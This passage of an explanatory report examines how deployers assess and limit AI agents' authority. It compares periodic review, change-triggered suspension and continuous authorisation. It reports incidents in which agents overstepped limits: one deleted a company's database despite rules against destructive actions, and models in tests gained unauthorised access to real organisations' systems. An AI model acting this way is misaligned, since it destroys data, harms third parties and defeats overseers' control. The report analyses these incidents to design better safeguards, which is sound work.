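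PocketOS therefore wrongly assumed that the token limited the type of action and the target. Nothing limited the agent to reversible or approved deletions through Railway's API, which deleted data immediately and without confirmation. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, and now applies the 48-hour delay to both the API and the dashboard.

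A competent assessment would have listed reversibility, and someone had already thought of the danger, since the agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions unless a user asked for them. The token was harder to find, because an assessor would have had to list every credential within the agent's reach, not only the tools that PocketOS had given the agent.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

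Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reported that a misconfiguration involving Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left an internet connection open. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The earliest incident was in April. In the most serious one, a model accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data.

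The testers wrongly assumed that they had limited the target dimension, meaning which systems the models could reach. A competent assessment would have listed network access, and the testers had considered it, because they described the limit in the instructions. They could have discovered that the limit wasn't in place by trying to connect to an outside address before each run.

Hsu and colleagues propose building such checks into an agent's record. A claim about controls fails if a control appears in the documents but not in the running configuration, as was the case with the offline tests. A claim about permitted actions fails if the agent's access rights allow other classes of action. The second check would have caught PocketOS's token, provided the tester knew that the agent could use it.

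Two other cases from the same summer differ in whether the testers had restricted internet access. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached the internet from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. The testers had put a limit in place, and a simple connection test would probably have confirmed it. In the other case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

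| Case | Dimension | State of the limit | Would a competent assessment have listed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Type of action and target | Assumed but absent | Yes, if it covered every credential within reach |
| PocketOS | Reversibility and approval | None on the route the agent used | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | Target | Assumed but absent | Yes, and the testers had thought of it |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Target | Deliberately left open | Yes |
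| OpenAI's test | Target | Present but failed | The dimension, yes, but not the flaw |

### Known dimensions or unimagined failures

People who trust early assessment can point out that every dimension in this table is familiar. In their view, the deployers' failure was not applying limits that security specialists have recommended for years, or not checking that those limits worked, rather than a lack of foresight. Experts quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* take this view. One blames the gap between the assumed and the actual configuration, and another says that authorisation has to be built into the infrastructure and that networks should block outside connections by default.

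Sceptics reply that this is hindsight. "Target" covers every system an agent could touch, so almost any harm will fit under it afterwards. An assessor who lists all 13 dimensions given earlier will rarely miss one, but has not chosen between them. The assessor would have needed to foresee that a token for web domains could delete a database, or that a real company would share its name with the fictional target of an exercise, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents. Assessors find only the failures they can imagine, and these were hard to imagine beforehand.

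The sceptics are right about the specific paths to a bad outcome, but a deployer doesn't always need to foresee them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protects a database whether the cause is a mistaken agent, a stolen token or a careless employee. Limiting an outcome therefore requires less foresight than limiting one path to it. But someone still has to think of the outcome, and a delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours.

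The OpenAI case is harder to reconcile with the view that risks can be foreseen, because listing and limiting the dimension was not enough. A deployer can't list an unknown flaw in advance, but it can prepare for one by adding a second, independent limit, such as keeping valuable credentials out of the environment.

### Why counting incidents does not settle it

The number of incidents that came from dimensions an assessment missed is a poor measure of how well assessments foresee risks, because nobody reports the deployments where an assessor found a danger, the deployer limited it and nothing happened.

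The number of incidents alone doesn't show what share of dangers assessors miss. Suppose 30 incidents came from dangers that assessors had missed. If assessors elsewhere found 70 similar dangers and the limits worked, assessors missed 30% of the total. If they found 9,970, they missed 0.3%. Some deployments without limits also escape harm by luck, so the absence of an incident doesn't prove that a limit worked.

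The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. The executive's own tally is probably over 80. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, according to Hamit.

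Similarly, a Cloud Security Alliance survey doesn't show on its own whether failures are rare in large fleets of agents or common in small ones. It found that 65% of enterprises had at least one harmful incident involving an agent, as IT Brew reports. If each enterprise ran 100 agents with the same independent risk, a rate of about 1% per agent would produce that figure. If each ran five, the rate would have to be about 19%.

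Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about 1 in 23,500. However, the limit's failure rate depends on how many of those runs had an open connection. If only 60 did, one in ten of them led to a break-in. A deployer that wants to learn from its own experience should therefore record how often each limit blocked something, how often it passed a test, and how many runs it covered.

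### Review on a schedule

If assessments will miss some dangers, deployers need a way to change limits later. The simplest way is a review at fixed intervals, which fits NIST's expectation that organisations repeat the Map function.

Suppose the retailer reviews its refund agent every 90 days, and a developer adds a tool that refunds whole batches of orders. If the developer adds it on a random day, the tool runs without a suitable limit for an average of 45 days. Reviewing every 30 days would cut this to 15 days but take three times the staff time.

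A scheduled review is better at finding slow changes. If fraudulent claims rise by 2% a week, no single day stands out, but a reviewer who compares this quarter's refunds with last quarter's should see the increase. A review can also show that the original assessment was wrong, even when the agent has not changed.

### Suspension when a listed change occurs

A deployer can instead list the changes that make an assessment out of date. Hsu and colleagues do this in the Agent Reliability Profile, their proposed record for agents in financial services. Each Profile covers a specific combination of model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and responsible owner. It is valid for a set period or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changing the model, adding a tool, expanding credentials or weakening a control can void the Profile or narrow what it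 covers. Some changes require only partial retesting, and others have no effect. The Profile's claim also no longer holds if the agent operates outside its stated boundary.

For the retailer's invoice agent, the list might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool that can change suppliers' bank details | Suspend payments until the retailer has assessed the agent again |
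| The supplier of the model releases a new version | Test payments again before using the new version |
| An employee rewrites the agent's greeting to suppliers | Continue |

A Profile is evidence about an agent, so voiding it doesn't stop the agent. The retailer would have to make the agent's access depend on a valid Profile, for example by having the payment service refuse requests from any agent without one.

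The retailer loses the agent's work while it is suspended. If the model changes every month and a full retest takes two days, the invoice agent is out of service for 24 days a year. If half of the updates need only a half-day partial test, this falls to 15 days. The retailer could avoid most of this downtime by running the old version during the tests, if the supplier still offers it.

Voiding Profiles causes more disruption when many agents share a platform. A company may build hundreds of agents on the same software, and one credential template that grants too much access would affect all of them. Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own Profile, and a breach of the platform's limits would void the Profile of every agent that relies on it. That is a sensible response to a shared fault, but the company needs to know how it will work while those agents are suspended. For smaller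 updates, Hsu and colleagues require a precise map of which agents depend on which components, so that a change voids only the Profiles of agents that depend on the changed component.

The list of changes is itself a prediction about which changes will matter. PocketOS's token had too much access from the day Crane created it, so a rule triggered by expanded credentials would never have applied. The list is also a poor guide to changes outside the deployer's systems, such as a new kind of fraud.

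### Continuous adjustment

Shajari, an independent researcher, goes further in his proposal of November 2026, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA). Under ACCA, software recalculates what an agent may do whenever a relevant change affects the reasons for trusting it. It works in four steps, shown here for a trading agent with invented amounts:

1. **A ceiling.** The principal, the person or organisation that delegates the work, declares the most the agent could ever be allowed to do. It might be orders of up to $10,000 in 50 named shares, without approval.
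2. **Evidence.** The software collects test reports, security checks and similar records. An item e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ) are both true, where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings.
3. **Claims.** The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "the agent can trade safely by itself in this market".
4. **Authority.** The principal's policy converts the supported claims into the agent's current envelope, which never exceeds the ceiling.

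Evidence can be valid without applying to current conditions. A report from tests in calm markets can be genuine and recent, and so valid, but not apply during a crash. The claim about safe trading is then unsupported. Under the policy, the software might cut the order limit to $2,000, require approval for each order, or restrict the agent to making recommendations, even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed. When the market calms down, or new tests cover turbulent markets, the agent can regain authority up to the ceiling.

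An agent's authority can change while its order is waiting in a queue, so ACCA numbers each version of that authority. In Shajari's example, the agent receives permission for an order under version 41. Its trading limit then falls, which creates version 42. The final checkpoint on the way to the broker rejects the order, and the agent has to get permission again under the new limit.

#### Envelopes that nobody can rank

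It may seem that any two envelopes can be ranked from tighter to looser. Shajari defines envelope A as contained in envelope B if A is no more permissive than B on any dimension. It follows that

{requests A permits} ⊆ {requests B permits}

Two envelopes are often *incomparable*, meaning that neither contains the other. Suppose A permits orders of up to $10,000 in any of 50 named shares, and B permits orders of up to $2,000 in any of 500 shares, including those 50. Only A permits an $8,000 order in a named share, and only B permits a $1,000 order in one of the other 450.

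This matters when a deployer lets software tighten limits automatically. Switching from A to B lets the agent trade 450 shares that it couldn't trade before, even though the maximum order falls by 80%. The deployer should therefore require the same evidence for this switch as for any other expansion. A safer automatic response is to permit only what both envelopes permit, which is orders of up to $2,000 in the 50 named shares.

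#### What the tests show

Shajari tested ACCA with scripted scenarios in one domain, trading with a simulated broker. In these scenarios, the software denied actions by default, reduced authority when evidence stopped applying, and restored it later. It did not adjust authority in response to irrelevant changes, and a local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker.

These tests show that the mechanism is feasible to build and follows its rules in the chosen scenarios. They don't show that the rules are good, that the software would detect a real market disruption in time, or that the agent would lose less money. Shajari claims to have evidence for one domain and offers no general guarantee that ACCA prevents harm.

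ACCA still depends on foresight, because someone has to declare which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody records that a test assumed normal trading volumes, a collapse in volume won't change any authority that rests on that test. Enforcement is also limited, because a checkpoint can stop only the actions that pass through it. PocketOS's agent sent its request directly to the hosting provider with a working token, so the request might never have reached a checkpoint in PocketOS's own software.

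### Choosing between them

The three methods react differently to the same change:

| What happens | Review every 90 days | Suspension on listed changes | Continuous adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds a batch refund tool | Found after 45 days on average | The agent stops the same day, if new tools are on the list | Authority narrows at once, if someone declared the dependency |
| Fraudulent claims rise slowly | Found at the next review | Probably missed | Authority narrows once claims pass a threshold someone set |
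| Markets become turbulent within an hour | Far too late | The agent stops, if the list includes a measure of turbulence | Authority narrows, and can recover later |
| A token had too much access from the start | Found if the reviewer checks tokens | Missed, because nothing changed | Missed, if the token works outside the checkpoint |

Most deployers should probably combine a scheduled review with a short list of changes that prompt them to revisit the limits. The list lets them respond quickly to new tools, models and credentials, which they usually control, and the review can catch changes the list leaves out. Continuous adjustment is worth the extra complexity mainly where conditions change within hours and the agent can lose a lot of money in that time. The retailer's refund agent already has a daily total that limits its losses, so it has little need for ACCA.

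### Before an agent starts or restarts

After an incident, the deployer has to decide when the agent may resume. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 call for a risk assessment before deployments, training runs and evaluations, though one assessment can cover several runs, National Law Review reports. The organisation should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

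Using one assessment for several runs saves work, but it assumes that the runs share a configuration that someone has checked. Anthropic's incidents are a reason to check network access again for each run, even if the rest of the assessment carries over.

The practices allow for risks that the assessment misses. They advise designing controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in National Law Review. Before a restart, the organisation should confirm that monitoring, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and record any remaining risk it accepts. The practices define near-misses as well as incidents, and a deployer that recorded both would have a better idea of how often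 its limits nearly fail.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. TechRadar objects that the organisations harmed in the summer's incidents were not training or evaluating such agents. It adds that the practices cover monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not the identities and tokens a deployed agent uses to act. PocketOS's problem involved a token, so a deployer that adopts the practices should also monitor tokens.

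NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until NIST publishes it, a deployer can adapt the restart checks to its own agent. If fraudsters exploited the retailer's refund agent, the retailer could replay their claims and a month of honest claims under the new limits to see how many of each would be blocked. It could also ask the manager accountable for the losses to approve the restart.
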